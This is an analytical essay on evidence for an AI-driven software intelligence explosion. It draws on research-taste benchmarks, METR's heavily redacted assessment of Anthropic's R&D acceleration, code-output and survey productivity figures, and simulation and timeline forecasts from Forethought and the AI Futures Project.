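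### Is it the models or the tasks?

Opus 4.8, which was tested in both studies, was statistically level with the best expert on TasteVal but failed twice on the open questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did somewhat worse on TasteVal, repeated the detector project using OpenAI's own agent software and failed in much the same way. Most of the difference between the studies' results must therefore come from the tasks, including how each study defines success. The separate coding agent in TasteVal doesn't explain it, because Opus 4.8 was about as efficient when it did everything itself (0.80, compared with 0.84 with the coding agent).

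Better models may still narrow the gap. The shadow evaluations did not include Opus 5.5, which is 2.7 times as efficient as Opus 4.8 on TasteVal.

One obvious difference between the tasks is that only some provide a score. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, and the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, while that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. If hiding the score also halved the efficiency of Opus 4.8, that model would still progress at about 0.4 times the best expert's efficiency, so the missing score is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

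Judging evidence well probably matters too. On TasteVal, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A visible score limits the damage from this habit, because work on a false lead soon stops raising the score. In the shadow evaluations, an agent that read too much into one small test could abandon a promising idea for the rest of the project.

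Models also seem weaker at choosing between ideas before anyone tests them, which TasteVal doesn't measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. With so few pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

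### Two tests at Anthropic

Anthropic tested smaller research decisions, using 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in early 2026 when the researcher was about to take a detour. Various models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

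Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so a model that wins half of the comparisons isn't necessarily as good as a researcher. The rise in the win rate from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative, but it relies on another Claude model's judgement of the proposed steps, not on the results of carrying them out.

Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents run a whole project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched the weak model's own performance, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the two researchers' time would cost about $12,000, so the agents scored about four times as high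 for perhaps 50% more money.

The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The task was more open-ended than the NanoGPT contest, but unlike the shadow evaluations, it gave the agents a score to improve. Their success fits the view that agents do best when they can check their progress. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic uses in its products. Because the score stops at 100%, it provides little evidence about returns once the easier gains are gone.

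### Varying labour and computing power separately

Ho and Whitfill, who estimated a return well above one for language models, argue that the debate over a software intelligence explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They think experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. The proposals in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* include assigning computing budgets at random, studying how gains change with scale, and measuring how much progress comes from better data.

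A company could randomly assign research teams to a normal or doubled workforce, and separately to a normal or doubled supply of chips. Suppose doubling both makes progress 1.8 times as fast. If doubling the workforce alone makes it 1.5 times as fast, λ is about 0.58, and with β at 0.4 the return to labour is about 1.5. If doubling the workforce alone makes it only 1.05 times as fast, λ is about 0.07 and the return is below 0.2. With automated researchers and a fixed stock of chips, progress would accelerate in the first case and slow down in the second. The company budgets that Whitfill and Wu analysed can't show which case is real, because the workforce and chip supply grew together.

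TasteVal includes a small-scale version of such an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn fixed chip time at 40 hours and varied how much Opus 5.0 thought about its experiments. Its efficiency was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium effort and 1.29 at maximum effort. Making the model keep thinking while experiments ran raised efficiency by another 38% and cost 53% more, though the 95% interval for the efficiency gain includes zero.

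They also recalculated the results as if every run had ended earlier. For any cut-off between 10 and 40 hours of chip time, Opus 5.5 was between 2.0 and 2.4 times as efficient as the best expert. A better researcher therefore seems to multiply the value of whatever computing power is available. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, at least on tasks this small. But one agent thinking for longer is different from a thousand agents sharing a cluster. The cut-offs were also applied after the runs had finished, and a researcher told in advance that only ten hours were available might have worked differently.

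If thinking could completely replace experiments, researchers could predict their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs. Models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the present trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, which is slow compared with a three-month doubling time.

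Even a perfect experiment on workforce and chips would not measure β. That would require the same researchers to start again from a later, harder state of the art. The archive of NanoGPT speedrun records offers possible starting points, such as the 12th, 40th and 78th records, but the models' training data may include the later improvements. METR started models from the 12th record and found signs of this, including a statement by Opus 4.7 that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR set those runs aside. A fair test would need a series of starting points that are all newer than the models' training data.

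### What short, checkable tasks miss

Experiments on small tasks can miss ideas that, like the transformer, help most at large scale. TasteVal uses a single chip, and the NanoGPT model has 124 million parameters. According to Josephson, a key dispute about a software intelligence explosion is whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

Some improvements from the NanoGPT contest clearly carry over to larger models. Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training, cut training time in the contest by 21%, and developers have since used it to train a model with a trillion parameters. However, humans discovered Muon, and the maintainer described the agents' later changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

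Automatic checks can also overstate the value of a piece of work. METR's *Notes* summarise a finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed a standard programming test. In AI research, a false improvement can do more harm than a bad code change, because later experiments build on it.

A short budget shows only the early part of the returns curve, where the apple-picking model predicts that agents look best. Redwood Research provides some evidence against a steady rise in cost with task length, because among the tasks that AI models complete, longer ones don't cost more relative to human labour than shorter ones. But this comparison includes only tasks the models can complete, so it can't show what happens on tasks they can't.

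Finally, the agents in these experiments are not improved by their own discoveries. For example, Opus 4.8 did not become a better researcher by making NanoGPT train faster. Kirgis and colleagues list some experiments in which agents' discoveries do partly improve the agents themselves. In one of these, the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code and are selected according to their scores on programming tests. However, some parts of the search process are fixed, so the agents cannot improve them.

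## What has been measured inside AI companies

The self-improvement loop is closer to complete inside AI companies than in any of these experiments, because staff use current models to help build the next ones. The companies have the records needed to tell whether each improvement takes more effort than the last, but they publish few of them. The most complete outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

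From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the review at the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

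### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

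The figure depends on which models are included. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

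Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It could be lower because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be higher because some growth rates have risen again recently and because the index has sometimes lagged behind the models' practical effects.

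METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If METR is right, the rest of Anthropic's research sped up by more than total progress did. Suppose growing compute and better methods each supplied half of the earlier progress, and compute still contributes the same amount. If total progress is now twice as fast, the contribution from better methods has tripled. If total progress is only 1.3 times as fast, that contribution has grown by 60%.

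These figures all measure progress per year, which can rise without the loop amplifying itself. If Anthropic's effort on better methods is also growing three times as fast as before, its return to research has not changed. METR saw data on several kinds of effort, but the public version doesn't include enough of it to calculate this return.

### How much of the speed came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI it would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace, and AI multiplies this by about 1.7.

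The 80% figure is for October 2026. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI progress have accelerated since 2023. Two straight lines described the progress best, one for reasoning models and one for models that answer without reasoning at length, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. One such cause, a new training method devised by people, therefore seems to have raised the growth rate on its own.

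Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, although there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. This finding bears most directly on whether improvements are getting harder to make, but it is also one of the least certain. METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in its final view.

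Outsiders can do little to check METR's work, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but the public still has to rely on the judgement of a small team that disagreed internally about evidence with several plausible readings.

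*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

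No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the difference matters only because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Eight times the code

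Anthropic has published one figure that doesn't depend on opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2021–2024, up from 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates the effect on total research output, assuming that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the output of both, because it would free only half the day. An eightfold rise in code output rules out fixed proportions. In the standard intermediate case, where the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is one, total output rises by a factor of 8 to the power of one half, or 2.83. The table shows the results for lower and higher elasticities.

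| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up of coding itself | Time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column hardly changes. In the top row, extra code soon stops being useful, so researchers turn to other work, and only an enormous speed-up could have produced eight times the code. In the bottom row, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend most of the day coding and a modest speed-up is enough. The differences in speed-up and in time spent coding happen to cancel when code output grows by a factor close to e², about 7.4.

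The estimate assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, and there are good reasons to doubt this. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote, by a rough estimate, 1.8 times as many lines. Correcting for this reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the gain per researcher to about two. People also use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a chart of every dependency in a project, which may be nice to have but not advance the research.

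However, Kwa's calculation counts only AI's effect on coding. If AI also made the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the result would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree.

The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. By mid-2026 AI was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code, so that share can barely rise further, regardless of how research progresses.

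More productive researchers still have to wait for experiments. Kwa reports a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that research speed rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' productivity and the 0.45 power of computing power. With computing power fixed, eight times the code means 2.83 times the output per researcher, which makes research 1.77 times as fast. Researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research.

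### Four times as productive, or twelve

Staff surveys give larger numbers. In March 2026, the median respondent at Anthropic reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. By October, employees using the company's best internal model reported producing about twelve times as much on average, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

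METR treats the October figure as very weak evidence because it came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little thought, and because one person's speed-up doesn't imply the same speed-up for a whole company. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

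People are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. In a later METR survey (2026), a wider group of technical workers said AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew the trial's result.

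Even a perfectly accurate survey would leave the harder problem of estimating how much personal productivity gains speed up research progress. Anthropic estimated in the spring that doubling its overall progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is very implausible. The disagreement is over the exponent that relates productivity to progress. If a fortyfold gain in productivity only doubles progress, the exponent is 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress 1.3 times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a fourfold gain more than doubles progress, and a fortyfold gain makes it 7.6 times as fast.

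METR's assessment doesn't settle which exponent is right. Its estimates imply that AI multiplied Anthropic's pace of progress by about 1.7. That speedup would take a true productivity gain of roughly twelvefold if the exponent is 0.19, but only 2.5-fold, Kwa's figure from the summer, if it is 0.55. The higher exponent seems more likely because people put little trust in the Slack polls. It is also more worrying, because further gains in researchers' productivity would then speed up progress much more.

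### What each point has to bring

Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to check whether the product of the three numbers in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration exceeds one.

The calculation sets the return to research at one, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. It estimates the response of capability to efficiency from studies of how ECI scores rise with training compute, which imply that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Nobody knows the third number, the response of research effort to capability, so the calculation solves for the value that would bring the product of the three to one. That value is a rise in research productivity of about 15% for each additional ECI point. A gain of 4.5 points at that rate amounts to a doubling, so the condition requires every doubling of efficiency to make research twice as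 productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower. A fourfold gain in engineers' productivity over 16 ECI points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency makes research only 48% more productive, and the product of the three numbers is 0.56. Engineers would have had to become almost twelve times as productive over the same 16 points to reach the threshold. The October polls did give that figure, but by then the models scored higher on the index.

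Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note and describe it as a first draft. Small changes to the inputs show why:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 0.7 | 21% |

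The estimate of threefold growth in efficiency covers only pretraining and is based on data that end in 2023. The next two rows use published estimates for the whole training process. Under the tenfold estimate, the threshold falls to 7%, so the observed 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

The last row shows the effect of counting AI agents as research effort. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If such agents took an average of 5% of research spending and the computing power behind them grew at that pace, total research effort would be growing 4.5-fold a year. OpenAI's share can't grow a hundredfold again, however, because it can't exceed 100% and so must have started below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues don't count agents because no company publishes how it divides its research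 budget between staff, experiments and running AI.

The 9% is no more certain than the threshold. It is based on engineers' opinions of their own output, but the condition uses the increase in all research effort, including experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold gain for engineers becomes a 2.1-fold gain for research, or about 5% per point. The 9% is also an average over the whole period since coding agents appeared, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the figure has been rising. If the first eight points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the next eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain, the return would have risen from 5% per point to 12%, and an observer looking only at the average would miss most of that rise.

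The gain per ECI point can also be estimated without relying on people's own reports of their productivity. Older work on the trade-off between better models and more computing power suggests that a one-point increase in ECI has the same effect as running 15 to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI gives the gain per point. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI, the gain is 1.5 to 3%. To reach 15%, it would have to spend at least half. This share is therefore worth tracking, since OpenAI's figure shows that it can change within months.

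### Five to ten times too weak?

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in "Where's the intelligence explosion?" (September 2026). He expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, but argues that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, that is a product of 0.1 to 0.2 instead of 0.56, or a gain of 1.5 to 3% per ECI point. Over 16 points, AI would have made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. This is closer to the other estimates than it sounds, because Kwa's figure of 2.5 for individual researchers becomes about 1.7 for research as a whole under Greenblatt's rule. Much of the apparent gap between "nearly strong enough" and "ten times too weak" comes from whether one measures what an engineer produces or what the laboratory achieves.

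Naam cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, in which the company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. On METR's programming tasks, by contrast, Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of three hours. Naam uses GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score to extrapolate a horizon of about four hours for that model, 16 times as long as the one in OpenAI's records. In Anthropic's figures, AI similarly collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

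This is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how well AI does research, but the sixteenfold gap is an unreliable measure of how much. Success falls only slowly as OpenAI's tasks get longer, so a small change in reliability moves the horizon a long way. Suppose the tasks in the shortest group typically take five minutes. A standard S-shaped curve through 86% success at five minutes and 80% at 15 would put the 50% horizon at almost nine hours. Raising success by five percentage points at the 15-minute mark would move the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to 37. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would keep the horizon flat even as the models got better.

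More importantly, the records measure autonomy, and the loop can strengthen even when AI isn't autonomous. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while AI mostly assisted people. Naam is right that a model that fails one short task in seven can't run a laboratory by itself, but a researcher who uses it and catches the failures can still get much more done. Naam also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change the conclusion.

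### Discoveries in public view

If AI has made improvements easier to find, the public record of discoveries should show some sign of it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for changes in slope around January 2026 in three areas.

Reports of security flaws have risen sharply. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Firefox went from 210 to 342 over the same periods. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly, and reports of more serious flaws have accelerated less than reports of minor ones, so the totals probably overstate the increase in important flaws.

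Mathematics also seems to have accelerated, though the evidence is harder to interpret. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but the number of papers is weak evidence of their value.

Progress in algorithms, the area closest to AI's own improvement, shows no clear acceleration across the seven long-running series METR tracked. The chess engine Stockfish has kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year, and none of that gain came from AI. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13% faster in 2022 and 0.6% faster in 2025. AI has contributed five records to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. It also set the latest acknowledged record in a similar contest for image recognition, cutting the time by 23%. The rate of improvement has not clearly changed in either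 contest.

METR finds this puzzling because in January one group reported using a simple AI system to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried. One possible explanation is that companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws with AI and very little on chess programs. Another is secrecy, since a laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train models has a strong incentive not to publish it. Anthropic has also restricted how much its public Fable 5 model will help with building frontier language models. The pace could therefore have doubled inside Anthropic while the public record stayed flat.

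Even when a company discloses a large gain in one component, the effect on the whole can be small. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. That piece must have taken up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up further could save at most about another 4%.

### Old problems and new improvements

The mathematical results of 2026 are the most visible sign of what AI can now do. OpenAI's models produced a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about when a system of polynomials can be reversed. OpenAI's Astra constructed a non-sofic group, an infinite algebraic object that finite ones can't approximate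 in a certain sense, which answered half of a problem on Ben Green's list of 100. Anthropic has reported a result on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Anthropic's account, which METR quotes, an employee who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model.

The best mathematicians had failed for generations to solve some of these problems. AI's solutions therefore refute the idea that AI can solve only easy problems that human researchers haven't got round to, and they make it much harder to argue that a limit just above present ability will stop AI research.

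Solved conjectures don't show that the next improvement in AI has become easier to make. The Jacobian conjecture was as hard in 2026 as in 1939, while the systems attempting it had become far stronger. An AI developer's problem, however, changes with every success, because each new model has to improve on the one before it. Determining whether that is getting easier would require data on the resources used for each successive improvement, which the redacted parts of METR's assessment might help to show.

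The proofs also do little to advance AI research. A proof about fluid flow doesn't make the next model cheaper to train, as a better training algorithm would. Success in mathematics may still carry over, since a system that can sustain a long original argument should also be better at research in other fields. But a proof can be checked line by line, while testing a new training method may require an expensive run.

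Matrix multiplication illustrates both AI capability growth and rising problem difficulty. In August, METR listed the matrix multiplication exponent among the series with no acceleration and noted that humans had made every advance. By the end of November, OpenAI had settled the exponent at 9/4, so a lack of past acceleration is poor evidence that AI won't advance a field. The result also means the exponent can't be improved any further.

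## Simulations and expert forecasts

AI companies publish too little data to determine the return to research, so forecasters have to fill the gaps with judgement. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden make such a forecast for a world in which AI already does all AI research. They suppose that a company has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They also assume that the company's stock of chips never grows and that nobody slows the work down to check it. From these assumptions, they estimate how many years of AI progress at the ordinary pace would happen in one year.

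### Four steps, repeated

The simulation is a short loop:

1. AI software doubles in quality, meaning that it improves by as much as running twice as many copies would.
2. The clock moves forward by the time this doubling took.
3. The next doubling time is the last one multiplied by 2^(λ(1/r − 1)).
4. The return r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software hits the limit of what is possible.

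Step 3 comes from Jones's equation with automated researchers. Because the chips are fixed, r is the return to research labour alone and λ is lower than usual. With λ at 0.3, each doubling takes 5% longer than the last if r is 0.8, and 3% less time if r is 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden draw four inputs at random, many times over, from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
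| Return to research labour, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of ordinary AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Duplication exponent, λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up is based largely on opinion. Five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would speed up AI progress by a factor of 2 to 20, with an average of 5. Since software accounts for about half of progress, that implies a tenfold speed-up of software. When the researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, the figure came to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

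They start with an estimate of r = 1.4 for computer vision. Two adjustments, for more capable models and for improvements made after pretraining, raise it to 4. Three more lower it to 1.2: the number of experiments stops growing, hardware no longer grows in scale, and returns worsen as software matures. Each of the five adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of one.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the limits by first comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. They then add guesses about how far software could surpass human learning, for instance with better data or without the brain's physical constraints. They get the λ of 0.3 by halving a duplication exponent of 0.6, because they attribute half of software progress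 to labour and half to experiments.

In 57% of the draws, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 41% it happened within four months. In 18%, at least ten years of progress happened within one year. Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

### A large burst that is already fading

The following table separates the different effects of the initial speed-up and r. It shows how many years of ordinary AI progress the loop produces in its first year, with the other two inputs at their medians. One year of ordinary progress counts as eight doublings of software, because software has recently doubled about every three months and accounts for half of all progress.

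| Initial speed-up | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 | r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 10.3 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 10.5 |

A company with a speed-up of 32 and an r of 0.8 makes 3.6 years of progress in a year, even though each doubling takes longer than the one before. The first doubling takes three days, and by the end of the year a doubling takes about seven weeks. A company with a speed-up of only 2 and an r of 2.4 makes just 2.3 years of progress in the first year, but its doublings keep getting shorter. After two years it has made ten years of progress, while the first company has made about four.

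The middle of the table mixes the two. The doubling time falls from 11 days to under 9 during the first five months. By then r has dropped below one, and progress slows for the rest of the year, though at the end of the year software is still improving five times as fast as before automation. So a developer could see rapid progress all year even though it accelerated for less than half of that time.

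About 58% of the draws start with r above one, and 57% compress three years into one. The two figures are close by coincidence, and some draws meet only one of these conditions.

The result holds under two changes to the model. In the first, part of each software gain goes into shortening training runs, and the chance of three years of progress in one year stays at 57%. In the second, the speed-up builds gradually before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year becomes 59%, and the chance of ten years rises to 32%, though this version also uses more generous inputs.

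### Guesses in a formal dress

A critic objected that the equations and random draws make the forecast look better supported than it is. Davidson and Houlden estimated that learning algorithms could improve on the brain's by 3- to 30-fold, and the critic saw no argument against 300-fold or three million-fold. Davidson replied that the model is very simple and that writing the assumptions down lets other people see and change them. But he agreed that the estimate of the distance to the limits was especially poorly grounded and that the true uncertainty was wider than the model's range.

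That concession matters because the limit, the least supported input, keeps the central case modest. In that case, with a speed-up of 8 and r at 1.2, the median limit holds the first year's gain to 4.4 years, while removing the limit produces a singularity in the eleventh month. The limit matters much less when r is below one. With r at 0.8 and the same speed-up, removing it raises the first year's gain only from 2.1 years to 2.4.

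The simulation also assumes that labour and experiments have an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. If research needs them in nearly fixed proportions, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests, 900 times as much labour might achieve little. The 57%, like Tadepalli's 49%, is a share of draws from chosen ranges, and Davidson and Houlden say the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". The more useful result is the qualitative one that a threefold acceleration doesn't need the extreme inputs that a thirtyfold one does.

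### Research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model that simulates the automation of research in stages, starting from the present. AI takes over coding first and then research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from each. In the model, each gain in software efficiency needs more research effort than the last.

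Better research taste can keep the feedback loop going even when the number of chips is fixed. Suppose each doubling of efficiency improves an AI system's taste enough that it learns 30% more from every experiment. If experiments continue at the same rate, the next doubling takes 8% less time than the last if it needs 20% more effort, but 8% more time if it needs 40% more effort.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the version published in August, includes Eli Lifland's estimate that the best human researchers' taste is worth about four times the median researcher's. That version also simulates training runs, since a better algorithm doesn't improve an AI researcher until someone trains a model with it. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely.

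A simpler calculation from the same update shows how the group arrives at a date. Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making software engineers at leading companies twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees pointed to a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027.

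### From August to November

In the group's current forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

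METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest reason for the change. The group inferred from it that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. When they kept only the simulations that match the 1.7 estimate, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027 in half of them. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the dates later. Simpler extrapolations, most of which ignore any further acceleration, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

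Filtering in this way is reasonable if the model is right and its inputs were wrong. But under the model the observation had less than a 4% chance, so the model itself may be wrong, and the group says it searched for the cause without reaching strong conclusions. The 1.7 is also uncertain. If the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, the low end of what would not surprise METR, the same arithmetic gives AI a multiple of only about 1.2. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so a multiple of 1.2 would hardly have been a surprise.

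The group has changed its forecasts before. In its 2025 scenario, AI takes over its own development in 2027. At the end of 2025, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the group moved its date for superintelligence to 2034. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Frequent revision is not a fault in a forecaster, but changes this large show that the evidence constrains these dates only loosely.

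Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he still puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving that year somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam is much more skeptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he again cites OpenAI's record of its own research tasks, where the 80% time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than these forecasts imply. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of the more alarmed forecasters, as wanting "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Because so many of November's forecasts moved in response to one heavily redacted report, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had moved for separate reasons.

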